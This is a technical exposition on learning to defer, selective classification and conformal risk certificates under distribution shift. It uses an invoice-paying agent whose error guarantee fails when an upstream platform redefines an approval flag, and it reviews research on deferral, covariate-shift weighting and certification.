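The percentages are the accuracy of model and expert together. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, the history-based version scored 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than the standard method, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

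These three annotators are unusual, because the paper chose them from the only 18 people, out of 2,571 in the data, who lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session. The paper also tested a simulated radiologist on chest X-rays, where the history-based version raised the average AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a negative one) from 0.792 to 0.836. But Mou and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the radiologist's drift and call the result a stress test. On hate speech, with three invented accuracy curves, the gains were 0.9 to 1.4 points.

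Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from learning the shape of the curve in advance. Withholding all feedback from the history-based version lowered its performance by at most 0.36 points. This version did less well when the expert's performance departed from the learned curve. When the accuracy of the expert based on annotator 1004 fell by an extra 15 points for five steps, its advantage over the standard method during those steps shrank from 2.15 points to 0.74. Feedback accounted for 0.39 of the 0.74 points, compared with 0.03 of the 2.15 without the dip. In another test, the session ran ten steps longer than in training, and the expert based on annotator 54 performed ten points worse than at step 50. The history-based version then did 1.58 points worse than the standard method.

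The method therefore suits a clerk who tires every Friday afternoon better than one who starts following a new office rule. Another limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that a system that has stopped deferring to an expert gets no feedback on that expert, so it can't detect when the expert recovers.

### Learning from the reviewer consulted

Dang and colleagues deal with that blind spot by having the system make some choices at random. The system sees an input and a list of the experts available at that moment, then either decides itself or picks an expert. It learns only whether the chosen action was correct. If it defers to one clerk, for example, it never finds out whether another clerk or the system itself would have been right. Both the list and each expert's accuracy can change from case to case.

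With probability γ_t, the system chooses uniformly among all available actions to keep gathering information about each. In the version with the most general guarantee, γ_t is the smaller of 1/2 and t^(−1/3), where t is the case number. Such random choices would be hard to accept for payments. With one clerk and the three actions "pay", "send back" and "defer", the system would choose at random for about 148 of the first 1,000 invoices and would pay roughly a third of those regardless of their contents. A buyer could restrict the random choices to deferrals, but the published guarantee doesn't cover that version.

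The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the system's total expected loss over T cases and that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. It states that

expected regret = O((B · N^(3/2) · ρ + 1) · T^(2/3)),

where N is the number of possible decisions plus the number of experts, B limits the size of the model's weights, and ρ limits the size of the inputs. The O means that regret grows no faster than a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. Since T^(2/3) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per case tends towards zero, but slowly: halving the bound takes about eight times as many cases.

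The result assumes that the scores are linear functions of the input and that regret on the surrogate loss translates directly into regret on the real loss. Inputs, availability and accuracy may change in any pattern that doesn't depend on the system's random choices. The most demanding assumption is a "minimizability gap" of zero, which means that one fixed rule does as well on the surrogate loss as choosing the best rule separately for each case. A meaning change can violate this assumption. If flagged invoices are safe to pay in March but identical-looking ones should go to a clerk in May, no fixed rule is best in both months unless the input contains something that distinguishes them, such as the date.

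The paper also proves a faster rate, proportional to √T, for cases in which one action dominates the others. The analysis scores each decision by its probability of being right, so the decisions' scores add up to 1, and scores each expert by 1 minus the expected cost of consulting them. For T = 10,000, the best action must hold at least 99% of the total score on every case. Even a free expert who is right only 5% of the time makes that impossible. The faster rate therefore applies only when the experts are almost always wrong or cost nearly as much as an error, which is when deferral has little value.

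Dang and colleagues tested a variant of the algorithm, with settings that the theorems don't cover, on 100,000 news stories in four categories. At first, each of three simulated experts was always right on two categories and guessed on the other two. Their specialities then moved to other categories while their availability varied. The system kept choosing experts who were usually right on the cases it sent them, and its overall accuracy rose during these changes.

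A reviewer can also be new. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) trains a system on many experts, then adapts it to an unfamiliar one using a small set of labelled cases that the newcomer has already decided. For example, a new clerk might work through 30 audited invoices, and the system would use the most similar ones to estimate how well the clerk would handle the next. This assumes that the newcomer comes from the same population as the experts used in training, and that the trial invoices resemble current work. Thirty invoices from before the platform's rule change would not measure the clerk's accuracy after it.

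### When agent and reviewer read the same feed

These methods don't cover the case in which the platform changes the meaning of `approved` and both the agent and the clerk rely on that flag. Mou and colleagues assume that P(Y|X) stays fixed, which rules out such a change. For the photographs and news stories, a program gives the simulated experts the true label and sometimes replaces it with a wrong or random answer. Each expert therefore has, in effect, an independent source of information, so a misleading input can't affect it.

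A reviewer who sees only the agent's record X has no such source. Apart from chance, that reviewer's decision depends on X alone, so

P(M = Y | x) = Σ_m P(M = m | x) · P(Y = m | x) ≤ max_y P(Y = y | x).

The sum is an average of each decision's chance of being right, weighted by how often the reviewer chooses it, so it can't exceed the highest of those chances. A clerk who sees the same screen as the agent can therefore help only where the agent uses that information poorly, for instance by misreading a handwritten amount.

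Suppose that half of the invoices the platform now automatically flags deserve payment, and nothing in the record shows which half. The agent can then be right only 50% of the time, and an experienced clerk or a stronger model with the same record can do no better. But Mozannar and Sontag's framework allows the reviewer to have information that the agent lacks. A clerk who asks the buyer's staff whether the goods were ordered and delivered might be right 98% of the time.

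If the agent decides 100 such invoices, with an average loss of €500 per error, it makes 50 errors that cost €25,000. If the clerk reviews them using the same screen, there are still 50 errors, and the review adds €1,000 at €10 per invoice. If the clerk asks, there are 2 errors, so the loss falls to €1,000 before the cost of asking. The buyer would break even paying €240 per invoice for that check.

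The other source helps only if the clerk uses it. If the clerk asks about only 30 of the 100 invoices and trusts the flag on the rest, the expected accuracy is 0.3 · 98% + 0.7 · 50%, or about 64%. A source can also look independent when it isn't. If the buyer's accounting system copies the flag from the platform every night, a clerk who checks there is reading the same information twice.

Comparing the agent's decisions with the clerk's doesn't expose the problem either. If both trust the flag, they agree to pay all 100 invoices, even though half the payments are wrong.

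*CT-GAN* (2019) provides direct evidence of this effect in medical imaging. It tested three radiologists and a lung-cancer detection model on 80 CT scans. Without the radiologists' knowledge, software had added false cancers to 30 scans and removed real ones from another 30. On the 20 unaltered scans, the radiologists made one error between them and the model made none. On the 60 altered scans, the radiologists misdiagnosed 57, 57 and 56, and the model misdiagnosed 56. The four agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A hospital that had a radiologist and the model check each other would have caught few of these errors.

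The researchers then told the radiologists about the manipulation and gave them 20 more scans. Their accuracy was still only 61% at detecting added cancers and 39% at detecting removed ones, and they mistook many genuine findings for fakes. The study used only three radiologists and deliberately deceptive images, so its error rates don't apply to invoices. Still, a general warning might help a clerk even less, because an automatic approval looks exactly like a real one, while an altered scan may contain faint traces of the change.

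Even a well-informed reviewer helps only if the invoice reaches them. Suppose that last year the agent was right on 99% of flagged invoices, and the clerk who asks colleagues was right on 98%. A rule learned from those data lets the agent decide flagged invoices, and keeps doing so after a change lowers the agent's accuracy to 50% on the invoices it affects. The buyer could instead send a small random share of flagged invoices to that clerk, however confident the agent is. If the change affects one flagged invoice in five and the agent gets half of those wrong, each check has about a 10% chance of finding an error, and 29 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

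## How an upstream change breaks the guarantee

The invoice agent's certificate is based on 600 accepted calibration invoices, 6 of which the agent got wrong. It gives an upper bound of 1.96% on the selective risk, with 95% confidence, as long as future invoices come from the same distribution. A change at the platform can break that condition without changing any number in the calculation.

### The step that fails

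Let P be the distribution of the calibration cases and P_g the distribution of the cases the agent accepts, which is P restricted to g(X) = 1. Geifman and El-Yaniv prove the guarantee for Selection with Guaranteed Risk by fixing the number of accepted calibration cases and treating those cases as independent draws from P_g. The number of errors among them then follows a binomial distribution whose error rate is the selective risk under P, so the binomial equation gives an upper bound on that risk. If future cases come from a different distribution Q, the operator needs a bound on the selective risk under Q, but the proof doesn't connect that risk to errors counted under P.

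"Conformal Risk Control" by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves its guarantee by treating the new case as equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. That step fails after a change that makes errors more common, because an error among the n + 1 losses is then more likely to belong to the new invoice than to any particular old one. The new invoice's expected loss is therefore above the average of all n + 1.

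The limit may still hold after the proof no longer applies. If the platform began to remove duplicates before the agent saw them, the selective risk would probably fall. But the buyer couldn't tell from last year's invoices whether the risk had fallen or risen.

### A different mix of invoices

A new mix of inputs can raise the risk even if the agent stays as accurate as before on every kind of invoice. In the earlier example, the agent was wrong on 20% of new suppliers' invoices and on none of the others. If many small building firms join the platform and new suppliers' share of accepted invoices rises from 5% to 25%, the selective risk rises to 0.25 · 20%, or 5%.

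The right decision for each record is the same as before, so this is a covariate shift. The buyer can detect the shift without any labels by counting the new suppliers. Weighting calibration errors on new suppliers more heavily can correct the certificate, provided the calibration data contain enough invoices from those suppliers.

### A move in the confidence scores

The threshold θ is a fixed number, so the certificate also fails if the scores change. Suppose the company that hosts the language model updates it, and the new version makes the same decisions with higher confidence. Of 1,000 invoices, 800 now clear the threshold instead of 600. If the agent is wrong on 30 of the extra 200, its selective risk rises to 36/800, or 4.5%. The buyer has a good chance of noticing, because coverage rises from 60% to 80%. If the update kept the invoices in the same order, the buyer could restore the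 original selective risk without labels by raising the threshold until coverage returned to 60%.

An update can also reorder the cases without changing a single decision. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, show this for confidence scores that come from the softmax function. If z_j is the raw score of answer j and z_top is the highest raw score, the confidence in the top answer is

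1 / Σ_j exp(λ · (z_j − z_top)),

where λ is a scale factor that a provider might alter when recalibrating a model. Take two cases with four possible answers each. In case A, the top answer leads the second by 1 and the other two by 10. In case B, it leads all three others by 1.5. With λ = 1, the confidence is 0.73 for A and 0.60 for B. With λ = 4, it is 0.982 for A and 0.993 for B. An agent that accepts only the more confident of the two would switch from A to B, although its answers are the same.

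With only two decisions, such as "pay" and "send back", a change of scale can't reorder the cases. For problems with more answers, Liang and colleagues recommend using the gap between the two highest raw scores, because λ changes the size of that gap but not how it ranks the cases. The operator would still have to adjust the threshold to match the new gap sizes.

### The redefined flag

Now suppose the platform starts setting `approved` on receipt for some suppliers. Their invoices make up one tenth of those the agent accepts, and half of them don't deserve payment. Suppose also that the records look exactly as they did before. (This could happen if employees used to have suppliers correct faulty invoices before approving them, so that nearly all of these suppliers' invoices ended up with the flag.) The agent reads the same kinds of records, computes the same scores and accepts the same share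 of invoices, so coverage stays at 60%. If it is still wrong on 1% of the other accepted invoices, its selective risk becomes

0.9 · 1% + 0.1 · 50% = 5.9%.

The error rate on accepted invoices is now 5.9%, three times the certified limit. Of 600 accepted invoices, the agent now gets about 35 wrong instead of 6. At an average of €500 per error, the loss per 1,000 invoices received rises from €3,000 to €17,700. The conformal guarantee, which limits errors as a share of all invoices, also fails. The agent's threshold had qualified for a limit of 0.7%, but the share is now 0.6 · 5.9%, or 3.5%.

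A buyer who monitors coverage, average confidence and the mix of suppliers would see no change. Raising the threshold might even increase the selective risk. An invoice with a complete record from a familiar supplier tends to score highly, so the affected invoices may be among the last to fall below the threshold. If the buyer halved coverage to 30% and all the affected invoices were still accepted, they would make up a fifth of the accepted invoices, and the selective risk would be 0.8 · 1% + 0.2 · 50%, or 10.8%.

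### How far the risk can move

The size of the change among accepted cases limits the damage. Let Q_g be the distribution of accepted cases after the change. The total variation distance between P_g and Q_g is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event A:

TV(P_g, Q_g) = max_A |P_g(A) − Q_g(A)|.

One such event is that the agent gets the case wrong, and the selective risk is the probability of that event. Writing R_P and R_Q for the selective risk before and after the change, we get

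|R_Q − R_P| = |Q_g(f(X) ≠ Y) − P_g(f(X) ≠ Y)| ≤ TV(P_g, Q_g).

This assumes the agent makes the same decision on the same record before and after the change. For a loss between 0 and B, such as the invoice amount capped at B, the limit is B times the distance.

In the example, suppose that every accepted decision is a payment and that, before the change, the agent was wrong on 1% of invoices from the affected suppliers and 1% of invoices from the others.

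| Accepted invoices | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Other suppliers, payment right | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Other suppliers, payment wrong | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Affected suppliers, payment right | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Affected suppliers, payment wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns, which is (4.9% + 4.9%)/2, or 0.049. The selective risk rises by the same amount, from 0.010 to 0.059, so the example attains the bound. This happens because all the probability that moves goes from right payments to wrong ones.

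A buyer who knew that the distance was at most 0.049 could add that to the certified 1.96% to get a valid limit of about 6.9%, but buyers rarely know this. Comparing old and new records without their labels (the correct decisions) gives only a lower limit on the distance, which is zero in this example. Estimating the full distance requires labels from after the change, and with those the buyer could measure the new risk directly.

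The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If new suppliers replaced all the old ones, the distance would be 1, even if the agent handled their invoices just as well.

A change can do more harm when coverage is low. If a change has distance d over all cases and coverage stays at φ, the distance among accepted cases can be as high as d/φ. Here d is about 0.029 over the 1,000 invoices, which gives 0.049 at 60% coverage. At 10% coverage, the same change could move the selective risk by as much as 0.29.

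Rabanser and Papernot give a related bound on how much a shift can widen the gap between a selective classifier and a perfect ranking. They measure the shift by the largest change it causes in the average of any function from a chosen class. If those functions depend only on the inputs, this measure is zero for the redefined flag, so it does not detect the extra errors.

### Two worlds with the same records

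A better detector might seem to be the answer, but there is a limit to what any detector can do. Consider two worlds. In world A, the platform still sets the flag only after an employee's check. In world B, it sets the flag on receipt for some suppliers. Suppose that everything the agent and its harness observe, including records, scores, error messages and documentation, has the same probability distribution in both worlds. A rule is any procedure that turns these observations into an action or an alarm, possibly with some random choices. If its inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, so do its outputs:

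P_A(alarm) = P_B(alarm).

An alarm that goes off in 5% of months when nothing has changed will therefore also go off in 5% of months after the change.

The same holds for payments. Let q be the share of the affected suppliers' accepted invoices that the agent would still pay under some new, more cautious rule. Nothing in the records shows which of them are faulty, so half of those payments are wrong in world B. To keep the selective risk there at or below 2%, the rule must satisfy

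(0.9 · 1% + 0.1 · q · 50%) / (0.9 + 0.1 · q) ≤ 2%,

which gives q ≤ 0.19. Even a rule that somehow singled out the affected suppliers would have to leave about 81% of these invoices unpaid. It would leave the same 81% unpaid in world A, where nearly all of them deserve payment.

By this argument, no rule that uses only these observations can pay such invoices in world A and hold them back in world B. A stronger model or a million more unlabelled records wouldn't change that. An agent that never pays anything is safe in both worlds, but it gives up coverage. The argument applies only when the observations have the same distribution in both worlds, so it doesn't show that changes in meaning are undetectable in practice.

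The argument does not apply to information that differs between the two worlds. Labels differ, because an auditor who examines recent flagged invoices will find many faulty ones only in world B. Timestamps may also differ, if an employee takes hours to approve an invoice and the platform takes a second. The buyer could also look at delivery records, read the platform's release notes, or submit a test invoice for goods nobody ordered and see whether it comes back flagged. A statistical detector cannot find the change without evidence of this kind.

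A buyer can rule out world B without evidence by assuming that P(Y|X) has stayed fixed. Corrections for a new mix of inputs rely on this assumption. If it is false, the buyer can't detect the mistake from the records alone.

### Selective classifiers on shifted data

Heng and Soh (2025) note in *Know When to Abstain* that researchers usually evaluate selective classifiers on test data from the training distribution. They derive the best possible confidence score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests. The score is the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x), where p_c is the density of inputs the classifier gets right and p_w is the density of those it gets wrong. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order does equally well. They approximate the ratio by measuring whether an input lies closer to training inputs the classifier got right or to those it got wrong.

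A change in meaning alters that ratio but not x. For the affected invoices, the odds that a payment is right fall from 99:1 to 1:1, so those invoices should move far down the ranking. A score fitted to last year's right and wrong decisions would leave them where they were.

The experiments on shifted data mostly change the inputs. Rabanser and Papernot distorted a simple artificial dataset, corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs with increasing severity, and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the shifts grew, accuracy fell further below what the same classifier would have achieved with a perfect ranking. The classifiers therefore made more mistakes and became worse at setting them aside, which Rabanser and Papernot call being "over-confidently wrong".

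Liang and colleagues report results for EVA, an image classifier that is right on 88.76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They averaged its selective risk over all coverage levels up to 10%, so the figures below describe its most confident decisions.

| Test images | Top softmax share | Gap between two highest raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 3.20% | 0.16% |
| Ordinary and corrupted | 4.52% | 0.24% |
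| Ordinary and unknown classes | 13.1% | 1.04% |

The unknown classes are objects that aren't among the 1,000 possible answers, so the classifier is always wrong on them. (The paper calls this label shift, in a different sense from the one introduced earlier.) With these images included, most of the ten scores tested failed. Their selective risk rose as coverage approached zero, almost to the level of accepting every answer. The gap score did much better, though its risk was still more than six times as high as on ordinary images.

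Shifts don't always have this effect. When Liang and colleagues added wildlife photographs from new locations to a test set from familiar ones, the softmax score's average risk over the same coverage range fell from 1.45% to 1.38%. For Amazon reviews by new users, it rose from 1.14% to 1.88%. These figures measure how well the score ranks the cases in the shifted data. They don't show what would have happened to a certificate, because the paper leaves open how to choose a threshold.

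Deferral based on confidence has a similar weakness. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) study cascades, in which a small model passes a case to a larger one when its confidence is low. As with any reviewer, deferral should depend on how much more likely the larger model is to be right than the smaller one. Low confidence is a good substitute for this difference only if the cases with lower confidence are also the ones where the difference is larger. They warn that a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, can break this relationship, because confidence that was accurate for the training data may not be accurate afterwards.

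The accompanying experiment tests a narrower kind of change. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained both models on photographs in which some classes had 500 images each and the others only 50, then tested them on equal numbers of each class. The larger model was more accurate on the rare classes, and a small network trained to predict which model would be right sent those cases to it. This network's advantage over deferral by confidence was clearer when more classes were rare.

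Such a network wouldn't help with the redefined flag if the larger model reads the same flag and also pays the invoice. None of these experiments includes a change in meaning, so the argument about the invoice agent relies on the arithmetic above rather than on measured error rates.

### A hospital replaces its record system

A model can depend heavily on how other people record data. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its electronic record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, which used different codes for every measurement. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the true year of each record and tested how models would have performed after the change.

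The data covered 21,877 stays in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. The models used 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die in the unit. For each year from 2003, Nestor and colleagues tested models trained on all earlier years. The models' performance fell sharply after the switch to a new records system, and a random forest's AUROC was up to 0.29 lower than in the first test year. Most models didn't recover quickly, even as records from the new system entered their training data.

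Shuffling the years hid much of the problem. Nestor and colleagues' random forest scored 0.82 when they split the same records at random into training and test sets, but averaged 0.76 when they tested it year by year. A random split makes the two sets exchangeable, so it can't show how a model performs when later data differ from earlier data. A buyer who calibrated and tested an agent on shuffled invoices from before and after the platform's change would make the same mistake.

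The researchers addressed this by having experts group the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, with both heart-rate codes under one heading. This cut the random forest's largest loss from 0.29 to 0.06. Grouping the codes automatically by their written descriptions helped some models but not the random forest.

The hospital case is the reverse of a meaning change, because the codes changed while the measurements kept their meaning. A program that checked for familiar codes would have detected the change at once. The study didn't test abstention, so it doesn't show whether a confidence threshold would have held back the bad predictions. Fixing the hospital's data meant merging two codes that meant the same thing, but the buyer needs to split one value of `approved` into two, and the record doesn't show which invoices an employee has checked.

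## Guarantees corrected for a changed mix of inputs

When only the mix of inputs changes, the old labels stay correct. The operator can reuse them by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that have become more common. This reduces precision, because the calibration data may contain few of those cases.

### Importance weighting

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the calibration data and q(x) its probability after the change. The importance weight of x is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Since q(x) = p(x) · w(x),

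Σ q(x) · E[ℓ | x] = Σ p(x) · w(x) · E[ℓ | x],

where E[ℓ | x] is the average loss on input x. The left side is the average loss after the change, and the operator can estimate the right side from old labelled cases. The equation assumes that E[ℓ | x] is the same before and after, which holds under covariate shift. It also requires every new input to have had some chance of appearing in the old data.

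Suppose the agent is wrong on 0.5% of accepted invoices with a familiar layout and 5.5% of those with an unfamiliar one. If 90% of accepted invoices are familiar, the selective risk is 1%. If many small firms then join the platform and the familiar share falls to 50%, the risk rises to 0.5 · 0.5% + 0.5 · 5.5% = 3%. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for familiar invoices and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for unfamiliar ones.

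Of the 600 accepted calibration invoices, 540 are familiar and 60 are unfamiliar. At these error rates, the familiar invoices contain 2.7 errors on average and the unfamiliar ones contain 3.3. The weighted error rate is (0.56 · 2.7 + 5 · 3.3)/600, which gives the correct 3%.

This estimate depends heavily on the 60 unfamiliar invoices. A common measure of the loss of precision is the effective sample size:

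(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 600² / (540 · 0.56² + 60 · 5²) ≈ 216.

The 600 weighted invoices therefore carry roughly as much information as 216 invoices drawn from the new mix. That figure is too high here, because the formula doesn't account for where the errors occur. Most errors fall on invoices with a weight of 5, so the standard error of the estimate is about 1.5 percentage points, which is what 127 invoices from the new mix would give.

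The exact binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted errors, but with only two kinds of invoice the buyer can bound the error rate for each separately. If three of the six errors fall in each group, the upper bounds at δ = 0.025 are 1.6% for familiar invoices and 13.9% for unfamiliar ones. Averaging them in the new proportions gives a 95% upper bound of 7.8%, compared with 1.96% for the old mix. Labelling more unfamiliar invoices would lower the bound most. If the buyer had labelled 600 of them and found 30 errors, the combined bound would be about 4.3%.

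### Weighted conformal methods

Conformal methods assume that the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. After a covariate shift, the probability that it is case i becomes w_i / Σ w_j, where the weight w_i is larger for kinds of case that have become more common. The SCoRE method in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) uses this idea, which Bai and Jin credit to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019).

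One version of SCoRE limits the marginal deployment risk, which is the expected loss from accepted cases averaged over all cases. (Conformal abstention limits the same quantity.) For a loss between 0 and 1, it accepts a new case when

(w_new + Σ w_i · ℓ_i) / (w_new + Σ w_j) ≤ α.

The sum in the numerator covers calibration cases that scored at least as high as the new one, and the sum in the denominator covers all calibration cases. As in conformal risk control, the formula counts the unlabelled new case as an error.

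Suppose 900 of the 1,000 calibration invoices are familiar, coverage is 60% for both kinds, and the six errors again split evenly. Without weights, the agent could accept an invoice right at the threshold for any α of at least 0.7%. With weights, α must be at least 1.7% if that invoice is familiar and 2.2% if it is unfamiliar. The minimum is higher for the unfamiliar invoice because its own possible error counts five times.

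The other version limits errors among accepted cases. For a batch of m new cases, it controls the selective deployment risk, which is the expected average loss per accepted case, counting the average as zero if the agent accepts none. For large batches this is close to selective risk. The method gives each new case a non-negative number E, called a risk-adjusted e-value, chosen so that the expected product of the case's loss and E is at most 1. It then finds the largest k for which at least k cases have E ≥ m/(αk), and accepts those cases.

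The proof uses the inequality 1/k ≤ αE/m, which holds for every accepted case. The average loss over the k accepted cases is therefore at most α/m times the sum of ℓ · E over the batch. Each of the m products ℓ · E has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected average loss is at most α.

Both guarantees hold for any sample size if the operator knows the weights. Usually the operator has to estimate them, for example by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and converting its probabilities into ratios. Bai and Jin prove only that, with estimated weights, the risk approaches the limit or stays below it as the data grow. An extended version adjusts the weights further and needs either the estimated weights or a model of the expected loss for each input to become accurate, but not both.

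They tested SCoRE on the selection of drug candidates, where the loss was the cost of pursuing an inactive molecule. In the main example, with 906 molecules, they created a shift by favouring molecules with molecular weights far from 400. The method had to learn this shift from data, and the average risks over 100 runs stayed within their limits. But the shift was mild. The most favoured molecules were less than twice as likely to enter the test set as the least favoured, whereas the two invoice weights differ by a factor of nine.

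### Adding a minimum coverage

An agent can meet a limit on selective risk by acting on very few cases. If it pays only the monthly telephone bill and leaves the other 999 invoices to the clerks, its selective risk may be very low, but the buyer has automated almost nothing. SCoRE's two limits have the same weakness, since accepting no cases satisfies both.

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a certificate guaranteeing that, on the new mix of inputs, selective risk is at most α and coverage is at least β. If the data don't support both guarantees for any threshold on a list fixed in advance, the procedure issues no certificate.

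Sometimes no certificate is possible, however much data the operator has. Suppose that after the shift, 30% of all invoices are familiar and above the threshold, with an error rate of 0.5%, and another 30% are unfamiliar and above it, with an error rate of 5.5%. The other 40% are riskier still. With a risk limit of 2%, the agent can accept all of the first group and enough of the second to bring the average error rate up to 2%. This gives a maximum coverage of 42.9%, which the paper calls the frontier, so the agent cannot meet a minimum coverage of 60%.

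Below the frontier, the cost depends on two kinds of data. The operator needs labelled cases to estimate the risk, and these can come from before the change. To check coverage, it is enough to count how many new cases clear the threshold, which requires no labels. Let n be the number of old labelled cases, m the number of new unlabelled ones, and s the gap between the frontier and the required coverage β. Up to constants and logarithms, the smallest gap that the operator can certify is

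s ≈ (1/κ) · √(β/n) + √(β/m),

where κ is how far the error rate of cases at the frontier exceeds α. Halving the gap takes four times as much of both kinds of data.

In the invoice example, κ is 3.5 percentage points. If the buyer requires 40% coverage, s is 2.9 points, and each term on its own equals s at about n = 400,000 and m = 490. The formula leaves out constants, so these aren't literal sample sizes. The proof that such numbers are necessary covers only risk limits between 20% and 90%, and fewer labels may suffice when errors are rare. Labels are still likely to be the scarce resource, because the agent's few errors must be enough to determine which side of a narrow margin it is on.

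### When the weights are unknown

The formula requires the operator to know the weights. Liu and colleagues prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on them, no amount of data is enough for a general guarantee.

The proof centers on many pairs of input types, with α and β both set to 50%. Suppose the agent is wrong on 75% of one type in each pair and 25% of the other. After the change, one type in each pair is 1.5 times as common and the other is half as common. The error rate over the pairs is then 62.5% if the types the agent gets wrong more often have become more common, and 37.5% if they have become less common.

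The operator can learn from old labels which types are worse, and from new unlabelled cases which types have become more common, but connecting the two requires old and new cases from the same pair. For any n and m, if there are enough pairs, the samples almost never include both an old and a new case from the same pair, and the data look nearly the same in the good and bad situations. A procedure that rarely certifies the bad situation must therefore refuse to certify some good situations at least half the time. As in the two-worlds argument about the redefined flag, the operator can't tell from the observations which world is the real one, but here both worlds satisfy the covariate-shift assumption.

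To make certification possible again, the paper assumes that inputs fall into K groups, fixed before anyone sees the data, and that the weight is constant within each group. "Familiar" and "unfamiliar" would be two such groups. The usable procedure works as follows:

1. Split both the old labelled cases and the new unlabelled cases into two parts, and use one part of each to estimate the K weights.
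2. For each threshold, use the remaining labelled cases to compute an upper confidence limit on the average of w(X) · g(X) · (ℓ − α). The selective risk is at most α exactly when this average is at most zero. To allow for errors in the weights, require the limit to be below zero by a margin ρ.
3. Use the remaining unlabelled cases to compute a lower confidence limit on coverage, and require it to be at least β.
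4. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, choose the one with the highest lower limit on coverage. If none passes, refuse.

### The audit of 1,024 settings

Liu and colleagues ran this procedure on artificial data in 1,024 settings, at least 1,000 times in each, with δ = 0.05. They compared it with a version given the weights and with several methods that don't guarantee both limits under shift.

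| Method | Settings with any certificate | Settings with significantly too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Weights estimated in fixed groups | 8 | 0 |
| No minimum coverage | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 662 |

The versions with known and estimated weights issued no false certificates. The large numbers in the last three rows show what could happen to an operator who read those methods' output as guaranteeing both limits. The methods never guaranteed both, so the numbers don't mean that their guarantees failed.

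Not knowing the weights greatly increased the number of samples needed. In one setting, the version with known weights certified every time once it had 16,384 samples, while the usable version needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. The two versions also differ in other details, so this factor overstates the effect of estimating the weights. More groups made certification harder. With about a million samples, the usable version certified every time with 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16. Replacing its risk test with one inspired by SCoRE made it certify slightly more often but left it about as conservative.

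Avoiding false certificates also depends on choosing the right groups. In a test designed to make the method fail, the weights varied within groups in a way linked to errors. The version usable in practice then issued false certificates, while the version with known weights remained valid.

Another experiment tested which measure of sample size predicts the number of labels the procedure needs. In one family of 640 simulated cases, the number of labels had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the effective sample size over all inputs, but 0.94 with a similar measure restricted to accepted inputs. An operator should therefore compute the effective sample size from accepted inputs, as in the example of 216, although a second family of cases gave less clear results.

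The paper then applied the procedure to question answering. The labelled questions came from SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia, and the new ones from NewsQA, which is based on news articles. The target was at least 60% coverage with at most 10% errors. The procedure refused in all 2,000 runs, 1,000 for each of the language models Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Refusing was appropriate here. A later check against the NewsQA answers found that, at 10% risk, the highest coverage was about 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. For Llama, treating the estimates as exact produced certificates in 99.9% of runs, all of them false, with an error rate of 27.8%. But a refusal alone is weak evidence that the target was impossible. In at least 575 of the artificial settings, the version with known weights issued valid certificates but the usable version never did.

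According to Liu and colleagues, *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) contains a theorem that can limit selective risk on shifted data with high probability. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum coverage, and it assumes that the estimated weights have a given accuracy.

### Rejecting unfamiliar cases

Another approach uses no weights but abstains more often. In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), an algorithm receives labelled training examples from P and the unlabelled test examples, which may come from any source, including an adversary who knows the algorithm. It returns a classifier that may abstain. The classifier is guaranteed to have a low error rate on the test examples and to abstain on few examples from P, provided the right answers follow a rule from a class of limited flexibility, as measured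 by its VC dimension.

A simple case shows why both promises can hold. Suppose a supplier's invoices are genuine up to some unknown amount and fraudulent above it. All the labelled invoices below €5,000 were genuine, all those above €20,000 were fraudulent, and none fell in between. Any cut-off between €5,000 and €20,000 fits the data, so the agent should abstain in that range and can decide safely outside it. It would abstain on few invoices from the old mix, because hardly any of them fall in that range.

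The agent may abstain much more often on the new mix. If every new invoice is for €10,000, it abstains on all of them. An upper limit on the importance weights also limits the rejection rate. For example, if no weight exceeds 5, a rule that rejects 1% of old cases rejects at most 5% of new ones. If the new mix includes inputs that could not have appeared in the old data, the weights have no upper limit and so put no limit on the rejection rate.

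Liu and colleagues show that no valid procedure can reliably certify a minimum coverage when the share of entirely new inputs exceeds 1 − (1 − α) · β, where α is the risk limit and β is the minimum coverage. For a risk limit of 2% and a minimum coverage of 60%, that share is 41.2%. Above it, the agent can only meet the minimum coverage by accepting so many new inputs that, if it got them all wrong, the risk would exceed 2%.

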